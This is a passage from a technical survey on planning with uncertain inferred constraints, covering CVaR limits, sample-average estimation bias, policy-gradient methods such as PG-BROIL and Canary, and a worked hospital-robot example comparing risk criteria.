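The right-hand side multiplies two unknowns, so the equation is not linear. Steimle and colleagues (2021) explain in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* that earlier exact methods for several candidate models encoded the policy with binary variables and solved only small problems.

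Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Approximate Bilevel Difference Convex Programming for Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, go further by letting the agent update its posterior as it acts and applying a risk measure such as CVaR at every step. The best threshold σ then depends on the state and the posterior, so a single variable is no longer enough. Because there are infinitely many possible posteriors, their algorithm starts with a finite set and adds more as needed. It solves a sequence of convex approximations.

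The linear program doesn't carry over to neural policies, even if the dynamics are known, because the network's weights determine the occupancy measure u in a complicated way and the planner can't choose u freely. The planner can still follow the gradient of CVaR. For the current policy, it ranks the hypotheses, finds the worst reweighting q and forms the cost function c_q = Σ_i q_i c_i. Unless hypotheses tie at the threshold, the gradient of CVaR equals the gradient of the expected cost under c_q, which standard reinforcement learning methods can estimate. Brown and colleagues name a similar extension with policy gradients as future work.

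The planner has to update q often. While the robot uses F, the reweighting puts 80% on θ_F, so G looks much safer, with a cost of at most 0.8 against F's 3.2. If the algorithm optimises fully against that fixed cost function, it switches to G. The reweighting then moves to θ_G and the algorithm switches back, without ever finding the coin toss that is safer than both. Small steps with a policy that can randomise reduce the problem but do not restore the linear program's guarantee of the best overall solution.

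A CVaR limit on the cost of single runs is nonlinear for a more basic reason, which is that the occupancy measure doesn't determine the CVaR. Suppose a robot passes a restricted door twice on each run and uses it on 4% of passes, at a cost of 1 each time. If it decides independently at each pass, a run costs 2 with a probability of 0.16% and 1 with a probability of 7.68%, and the per-episode CVaR at the 95% level is 1.03. If it decides once at the start of a run for both passes, a run costs 2 with a probability of 4%, and the CVaR is 1.6. The occupancies and the expected cost of 0.08 are the same in both cases.

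Adding the accumulated cost to the state, as He and colleagues do, restores the missing information but enlarges the program. With 50 levels of accumulated cost, 100 states become 5,000. For any fixed threshold σ, the expected excess over σ at the end of a run is again linear in the occupancies, so the planner can solve one linear program for each σ in a range. If the planner is also uncertain about the constraint, it has to track the accumulated cost under every hypothesis separately, because the same run may incur no cost under one and a high cost under another. Three hypotheses with 50 levels each turn 100 states into 12.5 million.

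## Estimating the tail from posterior samples

The linear program finds the best policy for the N hypotheses it receives, but the budget is supposed to hold for the whole posterior. Replacing an expectation over the posterior by an average over samples is called sample average approximation. For CVaR it turns the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula into

estimated CVaR = min over σ of { σ + (1/N) Σ_i (C_i − σ)₊ / (1 − α) },

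where C_i is the hypothesis cost under sample i. *Sample Average Approximation for Portfolio Optimization under CVaR constraint* (2024) puts the same expression into the constraint of an insurer's portfolio problem.

*How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (2026) shows that the conditional value-at-risk of a single policy can be estimated by ranking its sampled costs. At the 95% level, the estimate from 200 samples is the mean of the ten highest costs. With 30 samples, it is a weighted mean of the two highest costs, where the second highest has half the weight of the highest.

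### How few samples the tail holds

The CVaR estimate averages only the N(1 − α) samples in the tail, and the rest just determine where the tail begins. With 2,000 samples, the tail contains 100 at the 95% level and 20 at the 99% level.

Those counts assume independent samples, and a Markov chain does not produce them. Suppose the hospital robot's chain stays at θ₃ for an average of ten steps per visit. In 2,000 steps it spends about 60 at θ₃, which is the correct share, but it makes only about six visits, so one visit more or less changes the estimated probability by half a percentage point. If the lengths of the visits vary at random, the run estimates the probability of θ₃ about as precisely as 110 independent samples would. The tail then contains the equivalent of five or six independent samples instead of 100. Keeping only every tenth step makes the samples less correlated but doesn't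 add any visits.

A rare hypothesis may be missing from the posterior samples. One with a probability of 1% is absent from 200 independent samples with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. If breaking its rule gives a loss of 100 and all other losses are zero, the true CVaR at the 95% level is 0.01 × 100 / 0.05 = 20, but the estimate from samples that miss the hypothesis is 0. Reducing the chance of missing it to 1% takes 459 independent samples. A Markov chain whose visits to the hypothesis last ten steps misses it in about 81% of 200-step runs.

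### Why the estimate is too low on average

For any σ chosen in advance, the sample average in the formula is correct on average. But the estimate uses the σ that gives the lowest value on these samples, so it is at most what the truly best σ would give on them. The truly best σ gives the true CVaR on average, so the estimate is too low on average, or at best correct. *Stochastic approximation of CVaR-based variational inequalities* (2020) describes the estimator as biased but consistent, so the error disappears as the number of samples grows.

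The variant of route A that avoids the patient areas shows how large the bias can be. It costs 40 under θ₃, which has a probability of 3%, and nothing otherwise, so its CVaR is 24. With 20 samples, the tail is a single sample, so the estimate is the highest sampled cost. That is 0 in the 54% of cases where θ₃ is not sampled, and 40 otherwise.

| Independent samples | Samples in the 5% tail | Chance that θ₃ is missing | Average estimate (true value 24) | Standard deviation |
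|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 54% | 18.2 | 19.9 |
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 23.0 | 11.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | negligible | 24.0 | 4.3 |
| 2,000 | 100 | negligible | 24.0 | 3.1 |

The bias shrinks much faster than the noise as the sample size grows. At 100 samples, the estimate is too low by only 1 on average, but a typical error is about 12.

### Choosing a policy on the same samples

The bias gets worse when a planner uses the samples to pick the policy as well as σ. Suppose the robot must use one of ten corridors. Each corridor has its own hypothesis that forbids it, with probability 1% and cost 40, so every corridor has a CVaR of 8 and none meets a budget of 1. In 200 samples, each appearance of a corridor's hypothesis adds 4 to that corridor's estimate, so a corridor passes only if its hypothesis never appears.

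For a corridor chosen in advance, the samples leave out the rule against it 13% of the time. But the planner evaluates all ten corridors, and the chance that the samples leave out the rule against at least one of them is 77%. It then recommends a corridor because the rule against it is missing from the samples. A planner with thousands of possible policies has far more opportunities to make this mistake.

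*How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* measures the risk of the whole procedure as the CVaR of losses across many independent deployments, each with its own sample. This measure includes the added risk from sampling, which the planner's own objective omits. If many hospitals planned their corridors this way, and each robot stayed put when no corridor passed, 0.77% of deployments would incur a loss of 40. The CVaR across hospitals would be 6.1, although every planner's own estimate would be 0.

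*Sample Average Approximation of Conditional Value-at-risk based Variational Inequalities* (2022) explains that the law of large numbers is enough to show that the sample average converges for one fixed decision and threshold. An optimiser can choose the decision and threshold where the error is largest, so consistency requires the error to shrink for all of them at once. The paper's proof assumes that the uncertain quantities lie in a bounded set.

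### How large the error can be

A simple bound follows from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result on how far the distribution of a sample can stray from the true one. It assumes N independent samples and, in this use, a policy fixed before the sampling and costs between 0 and some maximum B. With 95% confidence, the sampled probability of exceeding a cost z is too low by at most δ = √(ln 20 / 2N), for every z at once. The expected excess over σ is the integral of these probabilities from σ to B, so it is too low by at most Bδ. Dividing by 1 − α gives

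true CVaR ≤ estimated CVaR + Bδ / (1 − α).

With 2,000 samples and a maximum cost of 40, the margin is about 22. This is much larger than the typical error of 3 in the table above because the bound has to hold for every distribution of costs up to B. Reducing the margin to 0.5 would take 3.8 million samples.

If the policy has no cost in any of the N samples, then with 95% confidence its probability of having a cost is below about 3/N, so its CVaR is below about 3B / (N(1 − α)), where B is the maximum cost. For 2,000 samples, a maximum cost of 40 and α = 0.95, this bound is 1.2. Showing that the policy meets a budget of 1 would therefore require at least about 2,400 samples, all without cost.

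*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) shows that the relative variance of a CVaR estimate, which is its variance divided by the square of the true value, is proportional to 1/(εN), where ε is the size of the tail and N is the number of samples. With 2,000 samples and a 5% tail, 1/(εN) is 1/100, so the typical relative error is about 10%, up to a constant factor. For comparison, the 3.1 in the table is 13% of 24.

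The result assumes non-negative costs, a positive cost limit and a positive VaR. The costs in the tail must not be too spread out relative to their average, and the sampled part of the constraint must stay comparable in size to the constraint's value. The cost must also have zero probability of equaling the VaR exactly, which is usually false when the posterior covers a finite set of hypotheses. The rate is therefore a guide to how many samples a planner needs, not a confidence limit.

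Error bounds are harder to get for the optimised problem. *Nonasymptotic upper estimates for errors of the sample average approximation method* (Krätschmer, 2023) bounds the error of the optimal value in terms of the sample size, without the usual assumption that the objective changes continuously with the decision. The bounds extend to divergence risk measures, a family that includes CVaR.

### Better samples and fresh ones

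Importance weighting draws hypotheses from some other distribution and corrects for it afterwards. If a hypothesis has posterior probability p and the sampler draws it with probability q, each draw gets a weight proportional to p/q. Suppose the hospital robot draws its three hypotheses equally often. With 100 draws, the standard error of the estimated probability of θ₃ falls from 1.7 percentage points to 0.7, which is as good as taking six times as many ordinary samples. (With three hypotheses the robot could simply compute all the probabilities. Sampling is for posteriors too large to list.)

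Go and colleagues use importance weights in their CVaR constraint. They train a neural network to approximate the posterior, draw from the approximation, and weight each draw by its likelihood times its prior divided by the probability the network gave it. The weights replace 1/N in the excess term of the program. Their training objective concentrates the approximation on the main peak of the posterior, because the weights then behave better. With inferred constraints, however, a severe rule may lie in a smaller peak that the network never draws from, and weighting can't restore a hypothesis that isn't in the sample. Their control experiments also use only 40 posterior samples for each simulated dataset. That leaves four in the tail at the 90% level, which they use for epidemic control, and twelve at the 70% level, which they use for drug doses.

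Stratified sampling divides the hypotheses into groups and draws a fixed number from each. Suppose the hypotheses that forbid the robot from entering the ward have a combined probability of 1%, and the cost of entering ranges from 10 to 100 among them. Two hundred ordinary samples would contain about two of these hypotheses, too few to estimate the group's average cost reliably. The planner could instead run one chain that always keeps the ward forbidden and another that always keeps it open, take 100 samples from each, and weight the groups by 1% and 99%. These chains don't provide the group probabilities, so the planner has to get them another way, for example from a long unrestricted run. Someone also has to know in advance which rules need their own group.

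Neither method removes the bias from evaluating a policy on the same samples used to choose it. To remove this bias, the planner can optimise on one set of hypotheses and compute the chosen policy's CVaR on a held-out set. In the corridor example, 200 fresh samples contain the missing hypothesis 87% of the time, and when they do, the estimated CVaR of the chosen corridor is at least 4.

The planner can make the check slightly cautious by keeping the σ from the first set rather than refitting it. With σ fixed in advance, the average over the second set is an unbiased estimate of a quantity that is never below the true CVaR. The second set can be much larger than the first, since evaluating a fixed policy takes only one inner product per hypothesis, although each new hypothesis still has to come from the posterior sampler. The second set should come from a separate chain with a different starting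 point, because a chain that missed a hypothesis in its first half may well miss it in its second half too. A planner that keeps revising the policy until it passes the check is also optimising on the second set.

### Policy gradients over sampled hypotheses

When the state space is continuous or the dynamics are unknown, the planner can't use the linear program and must also estimate the policy's cost under each hypothesis by running the policy. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extends BROIL to this setting with PG-BROIL. Like BROIL, it maximises a weighted average of the mean and the CVaR of the return over sampled reward functions, with weight λ on the mean.

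In each iteration, the algorithm runs the current policy to collect trajectories. It scores every trajectory under each reward hypothesis and averages the scores to estimate the policy's return v_i under that hypothesis. For a fixed policy, the CVaR formula is piecewise linear in the threshold σ, with a corner at each v_i, so the algorithm can find σ by trying each v_i and keeping the best. Sorting the returns would find the same threshold.

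In the last step, the algorithm computes an ordinary policy gradient. For each action taken, a policy gradient needs an advantage, which measures how much better the action was than the policy's average in that state. PG-BROIL computes one advantage per hypothesis and adds them up with weights

p_i × [λ + (1 − λ) / (1 − α)] if v_i ≤ σ, and p_i × λ otherwise.

With λ = 0.8, α = 0.95 and 20 equally probable hypotheses, the worst hypothesis has a weight of 0.24 and each of the others has 0.04. An improvement under the worst hypothesis therefore counts six times as much as an equal improvement under any other.

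These weights are wrong when only part of the threshold hypothesis belongs to the tail, because the rule counts all of it. For route A with λ = 0, the rule gives weights of 1.4 on θ₂ and 0.6 on θ₃, whereas the worst-case reweighting gives 0.4 and 0.6. The error is negligible with thousands of samples that each carry little probability, but with few hypotheses it can change the direction of the update. Counting only the part of the threshold hypothesis needed to fill the tail avoids the error.

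The method needs no more trajectories than standard training because it reuses each one for all the hypotheses, so taking 2,000 hypotheses instead of 200 only adds computation. The limited number of trajectories does make the v_i noisy. The CVaR of the lower tail of returns is concave in the returns, so this noise lowers it on average and makes the tail look worse than it is. Using too few hypotheses has the opposite effect.

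Javed and colleagues first tested the method with a known distribution over rewards, in three simulated tasks. In one, a point robot moves towards a goal past a grey region. Entering the region changes the reward by 50, 40, 0, −40 or −500, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20%, 5% and 5%. (The printed reward formula has the opposite sign, but positive values are favourable in the text.) The average change is +5, so with a high λ the robot moves straight through the region. At λ = 0.45 it partly avoids the region, and at low values it takes a longer path around almost all of it. In the other two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with a robot arm, the policies also became more cautious as λ fell.

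In all three tests, the worst hypothesis fills the whole tail, so CVaR equals the return under that hypothesis. The point robot's worst hypothesis had a probability of 5% at a CVaR level of 96%, the cart had seven equally likely hypotheses at a level of 95%, and the arm had a 10% chance of the worst outcome at a level of 90%. The tests therefore measure a trade-off between the mean and the worst case, and do not show how the method handles a tail made up of several hypotheses.

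Javed and colleagues then inferred the posterior from human preferences between demonstrations. In a task called TrashBot, a robot should pick up rubbish and stay out of a grey border, and the preferences covered only three pairs of trajectories. Over 10 random seeds with 100 test episodes each, PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces per episode and spent 0.1 steps in the grey area. Bayesian REX, which infers a posterior from the same preferences but plans with its mean, collected 1.6 pieces and spent 1.2 steps in the grey area. The mean reward function gave about as much reward for staying in the white area as for picking up rubbish, so the robot had little reason to look for any.

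| Task | PG-BROIL | Same preferences, mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| TrashBot: pieces collected | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| TrashBot: steps in grey area | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Robot arm: steps in uncertain region | 1.7 | 13.5 |
| Robot arm: steps at target | 102.0 | 94.5 |

In the robot-arm task, no demonstration entered the uncertain region, so the region's inferred value ranged from −1 to +1, and its mean happened to be positive. The planner that used the mean reward often entered the region, while PG-BROIL mostly avoided it. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 and the best of five other methods scored 1.7.

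The gains in collecting and scoring are large, but the safety figures are less certain. Javed and colleagues report results for the best λ on TrashBot and Boxing, and the robot-arm and Boxing results rest on three seeds. In a separate TrashBot comparison in their appendix, PG-BROIL spent 2.0 steps in the grey area instead of 0.1, more than Bayesian REX did in the main table. The posterior was also very coarse, because they kept only 20 samples from a 20,000-step run, so the 95% tail was a single hypothesis. Twenty independent samples miss a hypothesis with a probability of 5% about 36% of the time.

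Training became unstable when λ was close to 0. For the point robot, the policy trained on CVaR alone had a worse mean and a worse CVaR than the policy trained with λ = 0.2. Javed and colleagues suspect that the cause is the abrupt jump in the weights at the threshold, but entropic risk, which has no such jump, gave similar results.

The method needs a small change to handle inferred constraints. Because the reward is known, the planner needs only one reward advantage. It applies the hypothesis weights to the cost advantages, multiplies the result by a penalty κ, and subtracts it from the reward advantage. To enforce a budget instead of a penalty, the planner must also adjust κ during training.

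### Updating the threshold along with the policy

Lee and colleagues alternate between training the policy and adjusting κ and σ by gradient steps. With σ and κ fixed, the CVaR terms reduce to an adjusted reward for each step, so a standard algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) can train the policy. Their method then runs the new policy, raises κ if the constraint fails and lowers it if there is slack, and moves σ towards the quantile.

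The method relies on a duality result. If some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare for every threshold near the best one, then solving the penalised problem with the right κ also solves the constrained one. Lee and colleagues prove convergence with a single trajectory per update, under further assumptions about smoothness and the accuracy of the policy solver. This convergence guarantee is weak because it covers only approximate stationary points. The worst-case number of updates also grows with the eighth power of the required precision, so halving the tolerance can multiply it by 256.

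They tested the algorithm against PPO without constraints in simulated navigation tasks. Its average cost was 0.0 in all four tasks, compared with between 38 and 207 for PPO, but these figures cover only the last ten evaluation episodes. The reward fell in three of the tasks, including a drop from 24.3 to 2.6 in one where the robot has to press buttons, and rose from 0.9 to 2.4 in one where it has to push a box. In separate tests with a limit on walking speed, σ settled at the upper quantile of the robot's speed, as the theory predicts. The step sizes needed tuning, and training took between 5 and 18 million steps.

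When the tail consists of single time steps, the positive part can be split into rewards for separate steps. This doesn't work when the tail consists of hypotheses from a posterior, because the cost in (C(π,θ) − σ)₊ is already summed over each episode and averaged over episodes. Alternating between updating the policy and updating σ still works with a different reward. Given σ, the planner finds the hypotheses whose cost exceeds it and trains the policy on the reward minus κ times their costs, weighted by p_i / (1 − α). It then raises σ if more than 5% of the posterior has a cost above σ and lowers σ if less does. This moves σ to VaR without sorting, but more slowly than searching for σ again, which takes little time even for thousands of hypotheses.

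### Very small violation rates

As the permitted violation rate ε shrinks, fewer samples carry information about the constraint. Tangri and Calliess show that this affects two common approaches. One counts how often the cost exceeds the limit in N samples, and its relative variance is proportional to 1/(pN), where p is the true probability of violation. The other estimates CVaR, and its relative variance is proportional to 1/(εN). If ε falls from 5% to 0.1%, the CVaR estimate needs 50 times as many samples for the same relative precision.

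Their alternative, Canary, uses only the mean and variance of the cost, which every sample helps to estimate. Cantelli's inequality limits how often any random quantity can exceed its mean by a given amount, based only on its variance. For the hospital robot it leads to the constraint

mean + √((1 − ε)/ε) × standard deviation ≤ d.

The multiplier is 4.36 at ε = 5% and 7 at ε = 2%. The left-hand side is the largest CVaR that any distribution with the same mean and variance can have, so it is never below the true CVaR. It is 31.0 for route A, whose CVaR is 24.4, and 2.35 for route B, whose CVaR is 1.8.

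In three simulated environments with ε = 2% and 30 seeds each, Canary had the lowest violation rate and the lowest reward of the trust-region methods that limit the tail:

| Environment | Canary: violation rate | Canary: seeds within 2% | Canary: reward | CVaR method: violation rate | CVaR method: seeds within 2% | CVaR method: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot with a battery limit | 0.2% | 100% | 81 | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
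| Navigation around hazards | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| Grid of icy tiles | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

The CVaR method in the table, CVaR-CPO, should in theory be stricter than the 2% limit, since a limit on CVaR implies the chance constraint. It still broke that limit for every seed in the walking task, which fits the argument that noisy estimates were to blame. But Canary's constraint is also stricter, so part of its advantage comes from a wider safety margin and would exist without any noise.

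These experiments concern the cost of single episodes under a known cost function. Planning with a posterior is easier in one respect, because the planner can draw its hypotheses once and reuse them, while a learning agent needs new episodes whenever its policy changes. But Canary helps a planner less. Its relative variance is proportional to 1/(fN), where f is the probability of any cost, so it improves on CVaR only if costs are common. For route A, f is 10% under the posterior, and the relative variance is about half that of CVaR, ignoring constants. For the variant that avoids the patient areas, f is 3%, less than the 5% tail, so Canary has no advantage. The variance also comes from the same samples, so it doesn't account for any hypothesis missing from them.

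The constraint has the same form as the limits for a Gaussian posterior, with a multiplier of 4.36 instead of 1.645 or 2.063. A planner can therefore enforce it with a second-order cone program without assuming that the costs are Gaussian. However, the constraint rejects some policies that a CVaR limit would allow.

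## The policies each criterion selects from one posterior

The hospital robot's posterior has only three hypotheses, so its planner can find the best policy under each criterion exactly, without sampling. Routes A, B and C earn rewards of 10, 8 and 5, and the cost budget is 1. Costs arise only under θ₂ (probability 7%) and θ₃ (3%). Route A has a cost of 1 under θ₂ and 40 under θ₃, route B has a cost of 1.5 under θ₂ and 2 under θ₃, and route C has none. The robot may choose its route at random, taking A, B and C on shares u_A, u_B and u_C of its runs.

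### Four limits, four policies

A 5% chance constraint lets the planner ignore θ₃, so the robot takes route A on every run and earns 10. If θ₃ is true, every run costs 40. A planner that considered only the most probable hypothesis, θ₁, would choose the same policy.

A limit on the mean cost requires 1.27u_A + 0.165u_B ≤ 1. Route A alone breaks this limit and route B leaves most of the budget unused, so the best policy mixes them until the budget runs out:

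0.165 + 1.105u_A = 1, which gives u_A = 0.756.

The robot takes route A on 75.6% of runs and route B on 24.4%, for a reward of 9.51. Mixing A with C would allow route A on 78.7% of runs but earn only 8.94.

For the 95% CVaR limit, any mixture of routes costs at least as much under θ₃ as under θ₂. The worst 5% therefore always consists of all of θ₃ and 2 percentage points of θ₂, and the limit is

0.4(u_A + 1.5u_B) + 0.6(40u_A + 2u_B) = 24.4u_A + 1.8u_B ≤ 1.

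Switching from route C to route B adds 3/1.8 = 1.67 reward per unit of added CVaR, while switching to route A adds 5/24.4 = 0.20. The planner therefore uses its whole CVaR budget on B, which gives u_B = 1/1.8 = 55.6%. Route C gets the other 44.4%, and the reward is 6.67.

A planner that has to satisfy every hypothesis faces the tightest limit under θ₃, where 40u_A + 2u_B ≤ 1. It uses B and C half the time each and earns 6.5.

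| Limit | Policy | Reward | Cost under θ₂ | Cost under θ₃ | Mean cost | Probability of violation | CVaR (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance constraint | A always | 10 | 1 | 40 | 1.27 | 3% | 24.4 |
| Mean cost | 75.6% A, 24.4% B | 9.51 | 1.12 | 30.7 | 1 | 10% | 18.9 |
| 95% CVaR | 55.6% B, 44.4% C | 6.67 | 0.83 | 1.11 | 0.09 | 3% | 1 |
| Every hypothesis | 50% B, 50% C | 6.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.08 | 0% | 0.9 |

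Here the chance constraint protects the sterile area less than the mean does, although people usually adopt a chance constraint to be more cautious than the mean. The mean includes the cost of 40, weighted at 3%, while the chance constraint leaves it out. The mean-cost policy has a higher probability of violation, 10% against 3%, but only because it is over budget by 0.12 under θ₂.

When both limits apply, the best policy is 76.7% A, 15.5% B and 7.8% C, with a reward of 9.30 and a cost of 31.0 under θ₃. This is slightly worse for the sterile area than the mean limit alone, because the robot must give up some of route B to stay within budget under θ₂.

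The CVaR limit reduces the cost under θ₃ from 40 to 1.11, but the robot loses a third of its reward on every run, including in the 90% case where there is no special rule. Compared with always taking route A, it gives up 3.33 of reward to save 1.18 of expected cost, or about 2.8 of reward per unit of cost. Someone willing to trade reward for cost one for one would find this far too cautious, but it makes sense for someone who thinks that entering a sterile area on every run, perhaps for weeks before anybody notices, is much worse than forty times a small cost.

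Hospital staff may also object to a robot that picks its route at random. If it has to use a single route, the chance constraint selects A (reward 10), the mean limit selects B (reward 8), and the CVaR limit and the requirement to satisfy every hypothesis both select C (reward 5). Ruling out random choice therefore lowers the reward most under the CVaR limit.

### Tightening the limits

Lowering ε from 5% to 2% cuts the chance-constrained robot's reward from 10 to 6.5. At 2% the planner can no longer ignore θ₂ or θ₃, so it has to satisfy every hypothesis. No value of ε gives a reward in between, because the robot takes route A on every run if ε is at least 3% and splits its runs between B and C if ε is smaller.

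The CVaR limit gives a whole range of policies:

| Level α | Policy | Reward | Cost under θ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean cost) | 75.6% A, 24.4% B | 9.51 | 30.7 |
| 50% | 30.3% A, 69.7% B | 8.61 | 13.5 |
| 83.5% | B always | 8 | 2 |
| 90% | 60.6% B, 39.4% C | 6.82 | 1.21 |
| 95% | 55.6% B, 44.4% C | 6.67 | 1.11 |
| 97% and above | 50% B, 50% C | 6.5 | 1 |

Going from the mean to a CVaR level of 83.5% provides most of the protection, lowering the cost under θ₃ from 30.7 to 2 while reducing reward by 1.51. Raising the level to 95% lowers the cost only to 1.11 and reduces reward by another 1.33.

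Up to a level of 90%, the CVaR limit is equivalent to a limit on the mean cost with a smaller budget. The tail then includes all of θ₂ and θ₃, and the rest of it has zero cost, so CVaR is the mean cost divided by 1 − α. At the 90% level, CVaR ≤ 1 means a mean cost of at most 0.1. The same holds whenever the hypotheses under which a policy has any cost have a total posterior probability of at most 1 − α. A planner could then use the average cost function c̄ with a budget of (1 − α)d and get the same policy. CVaR selects a different policy only when the costly hypotheses have a total probability above 1 − α, as they do here at 95%.

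### Penalties and floors

Minimising CVaR alone selects route C, the only route with no cost under any hypothesis, and ignores the 3-unit difference in reward between B and C.

If the planner maximises reward minus κ times CVaR, the three routes score 10 − 24.4κ, 8 − 1.8κ and 5. Route A scores highest for κ below 2/22.6, or about 0.088, route B from there to 3/1.8 = 5/3, and route C above that. As with the cleaning robot, the mixture that the CVaR limit selects is never the only best option, and it ties with B and C only at κ = 5/3.

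The range of κ that selects route A is narrow, and a designer could easily choose a value on the wrong side of it. With κ = 0.08 the robot always takes A, which has a cost of 40 under θ₃, and with κ = 0.1 it never does. A designer can instead set a minimum reward and minimise CVaR subject to it. With a minimum of 7, the robot takes B two-thirds of the time and C one-third, for a CVaR of 1.2. With a minimum of 9, it takes A and B half the time each, and the CVaR rises to 13.1.

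A limit on the equally weighted average of the mean and CVaR is the mildest of the cautious options. Route B's average is 0.98, so the robot takes route A on about 0.15% of runs and route B on the rest, and earns 8.00.

### When both actions are risky

In the robot example, one route is safe under every hypothesis. Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on two problems with no such option, using different values of λ, the weight on the mean return.

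The first problem is machine replacement, a standard test in which a factory chooses whether to replace the parts of an ageing machine. Brown and colleagues use four stages of ageing and a discount factor of 0.95. The cost of doing nothing follows a gamma distribution with a low mean and a tail that grows as the machine ages, and the cost of replacing parts follows a normal distribution. There are no demonstrations, so these distributions serve as a prior. Brown and colleagues draw 2,000 reward functions from them and set α = 0.99.

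With λ = 1, BROIL optimizes only the mean and never repairs the machine. As λ falls, the policy repairs some of the time. With λ = 0, BROIL optimizes only CVaR, and the policy repairs with some probability in the second and third stages and always in the fourth.

BROIL randomises here even though it has no budget to use up, probably for the same reason that a coin toss between policies F and G was safer than either policy alone. The draws that give neglect a high loss may not be the ones that give repair a high loss, so mixing the two actions lowers the average loss over the tail.

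Brown and colleagues report a large improvement in CVaR for a small loss in expected return. They appear to measure both on the samples the planner optimised over, so the improvement would probably be somewhat smaller on fresh samples.

### An ambiguous demonstration

The second problem is a grid with white and red cells and an exit in the bottom right corner. The agent sees one demonstration, which shows some preference for white cells over red ones and for leaving the grid. It shows nothing about what to do in the top right, where the shortest way out goes through red cells. Brown and colleagues draw 2,000 reward functions from the posterior, set α = 0.95 and compare the policies of several methods:

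| Method | How it treats uncertainty | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning | Ignores risk and matches the demonstrator's average use of each colour, with as much randomness as possible | Highly random, sometimes cuts through red and sometimes moves away from the exit |
| BROIL, λ = 1 | Uses the mean reward | Takes a shortcut through red cells |
| LPAL | Assumes the worst reward function, however improbable | Always avoids red, but moves very randomly and does not always leave quickly |
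| BROIL, λ = 0 | Maximises the CVaR of the return | Cuts through the red cell on the far right |
| BROIL with baseline regret, λ = 0 | Maximises the CVaR of the return minus the demonstrator's return | Avoids red completely |

Linear programming apprenticeship learning (LPAL) is the maximin method in this comparison. It penalises the largest difference from the demonstrator's totals for each colour, which pushes its policy to match those totals exactly and makes its movements random.

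The most risk-averse version of BROIL walks through a red cell because white cells may be costly too. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that an agent can leave by crossing either six white cells or one red cell and two white ones. Under one hypothesis, a white cell costs 0.6 and a red cell costs 0.8. Under another, equally likely hypothesis, a white cell costs nothing and a red cell costs 1.

| | White 0.6, red 0.8 | White 0, red 1 | Worst case |
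|---|---|---|---|
| Long way, cost | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Shortcut, cost | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Long way, cost minus demonstrator's | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut, cost minus demonstrator's | −1.6 | 1 | 1 |

With two equally likely hypotheses, CVaR at the 95% level is the cost under the worse one. An agent that minimizes the CVaR of its own cost takes the shortcut, because the long way has a high cost if white cells are costly. If the demonstrator also crossed six white cells, subtracting the demonstrator's cost removes the penalty on the long way, so the agent avoids red.

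Keeping the reward separate from the constraint would remove most of this difficulty. The penalty for a long walk would then be part of the known reward, and the posterior would cover only whether red cells are forbidden. A small enough limit on CVaR would keep the agent out of them.

In the same experiment, the CVaR policy chose a different action from the demonstrator in one state. The demonstrator model allowed for occasional mistakes. With a setting that made mistakes much less likely, the policy matched every demonstrated action.

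Both versions of BROIL had better returns across the posterior than maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and LPAL. The baseline-regret version was better than those two methods in both expected return and CVaR. But Brown and colleagues chose not to fix a true reward function and scored every method against the posterior, which BROIL optimises over and the other two methods ignore. The comparison therefore shows that BROIL optimises its own objective well, but not which policy the demonstrator would have preferred.

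### Limits from physical models

Go and colleagues compare a chance constraint with CVaR in problems where the posterior covers the parameters of a physical model rather than a set of rules. In their epidemic model, the planner chooses how quickly to quarantine people with and without symptoms. Faster quarantine costs the economy more, and the constraint requires infections to fall at a minimum rate. In their drug model, the planner chooses the smallest dose that gives enough average exposure while keeping the peak concentration in the blood below a toxic threshold.

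The experiment compares times for taking a single measurement. Measuring on day 5 of the epidemic or at hour 17 after the drug dose gives the most information about the parameters. With a 90% chance constraint, the expected cost of controlling the epidemic is lowest, and almost flat, for measurements between days 7 and 10. CVaR at the 90% level gives a similar pattern. For the drug, measurements between about hours 15 and 23 work well, and a search selects hour 22 under both an 80% chance constraint and CVaR at the 70% level.

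Go and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that their conclusions do not depend on the risk measure. In the drug problem, however, the agreement follows from how they set up the problem. The toxicity limit sets a maximum dose, and the exposure requirement sets a minimum. Since the planner minimises the dose, it chooses the minimum whenever an acceptable dose exists, whichever risk measure determines the maximum. The risk measure matters only when the maximum falls below the minimum and no dose is acceptable. For the chance constraint, they replace the cost in such cases with the average over the cases that have a solution, which hides part of the difference a stricter criterion would make.

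They also define a version that evaluates the constraint at the average parameter values, although the comparisons they report are between the chance constraint and CVaR. Their prior allows a rough calculation of how the three would differ. It gives the logarithm of the volume through which the drug spreads a standard deviation of 0.2. If nothing else were uncertain, and we set the dose that is just safe at the median volume to 1, the ceilings would be:

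| Criterion | Highest dose allowed |
|---|---|
| Constraint at the average volume | 1.02 |
| 80% chance constraint | 0.85 |
| 70% CVaR | 0.79 |

These ceilings differ much less than the hospital robot's policies do, because the drug's worst cases are only moderately worse than its typical ones. With such a smooth posterior, CVaR at 70% allows the same dose as a chance constraint at about 88%. The physical model also determines how bad each violation is, since concentration has a unit and a known threshold.

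### Limits inferred from demonstrations

In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) plan with constraints that a robot infers from demonstrations. They assume that each demonstration is locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it without breaking a constraint. Constraints that fit all the demonstrations keep their prior probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, and all others get probability zero. Unlike BICRL, this model can rule out constraints, but infinitely many may remain.

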